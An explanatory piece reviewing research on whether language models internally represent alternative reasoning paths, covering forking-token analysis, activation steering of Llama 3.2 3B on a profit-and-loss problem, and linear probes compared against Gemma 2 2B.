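A reasoning model that writes its steps in text could have written different ones and reached a different answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to measure this from outputs alone. At each token of a finished text, researchers try the other tokens that the model might have written, let it complete the text many times, and record the final answers. The share of continuations that end in answer A is

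share of A = Σ P(token) × (share of continuations after that token that end in A)

Suppose a model's next token is "profit" with probability 60% and "loss" with probability 40%, and it goes on to answer A in 90% of cases after "profit" and 5% after "loss". Overall, it answers A in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56% of cases. In GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes turned an uncertain answer into a nearly certain one. Such percentages describe the answers the model would write, but it does not necessarily represent those answers in advance.

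Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for signs of these other continuations in the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. One of their problems asks for the profit or loss on a book that sells for 25.75. An earlier sale at 27.50 made a 10% profit, so the book cost 25 and the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model wrote that it would calculate the loss, and answered with a 3% loss. A fair share of the continuations that started before the word "loss" reached the correct answer, but almost none of those that started after it did.

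The researchers then steered the model towards the correct answer, starting from a given token and using the difference between its average activations in 500 texts that ended in this answer and 500 that did not. Steering worked fairly well before the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. Across the tokens of this text, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the share of unsteered continuations that reached the same answer. The correlation averaged 0.64 over four problems, which the researchers had chosen because the model was unsure of the answer.

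Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model still has other paths available. But the text already written could produce the same pattern. Once the model has written that it will calculate a loss, an answer of "3% profit" no longer fits, and steering has to overcome that mismatch. This could happen even if the model had not represented the other path before it wrote "loss".

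Their second experiment partly addresses this objection. Using ten problems, they trained linear probes to predict the share of each answer from Llama's activations at each token. They also trained the same kind of probe on the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the same text. If the text alone revealed the shares, both probes should do equally well. The probe on Llama had an error of 0.11 and the one on Gemma 0.19, where 0 is a perfect prediction and always predicting the most common answer gives 0.85.

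Most of the information was therefore available to another model processing the same text. Llama's own activations seem to add something, although Gemma is a smaller model and may have extracted less from the text. The probes were also tested on tokens from the texts they were trained on. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar shares, so a probe could do well partly by identifying where in the text a token came from.

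Even a perfect probe of this kind would recover only a forecast of the model's answers. A forecast that 40% of continuations will end in "3% profit" doesn't include the steps that lead to that answer, and it can be accurate even if the model hasn't checked whether the answer is right.
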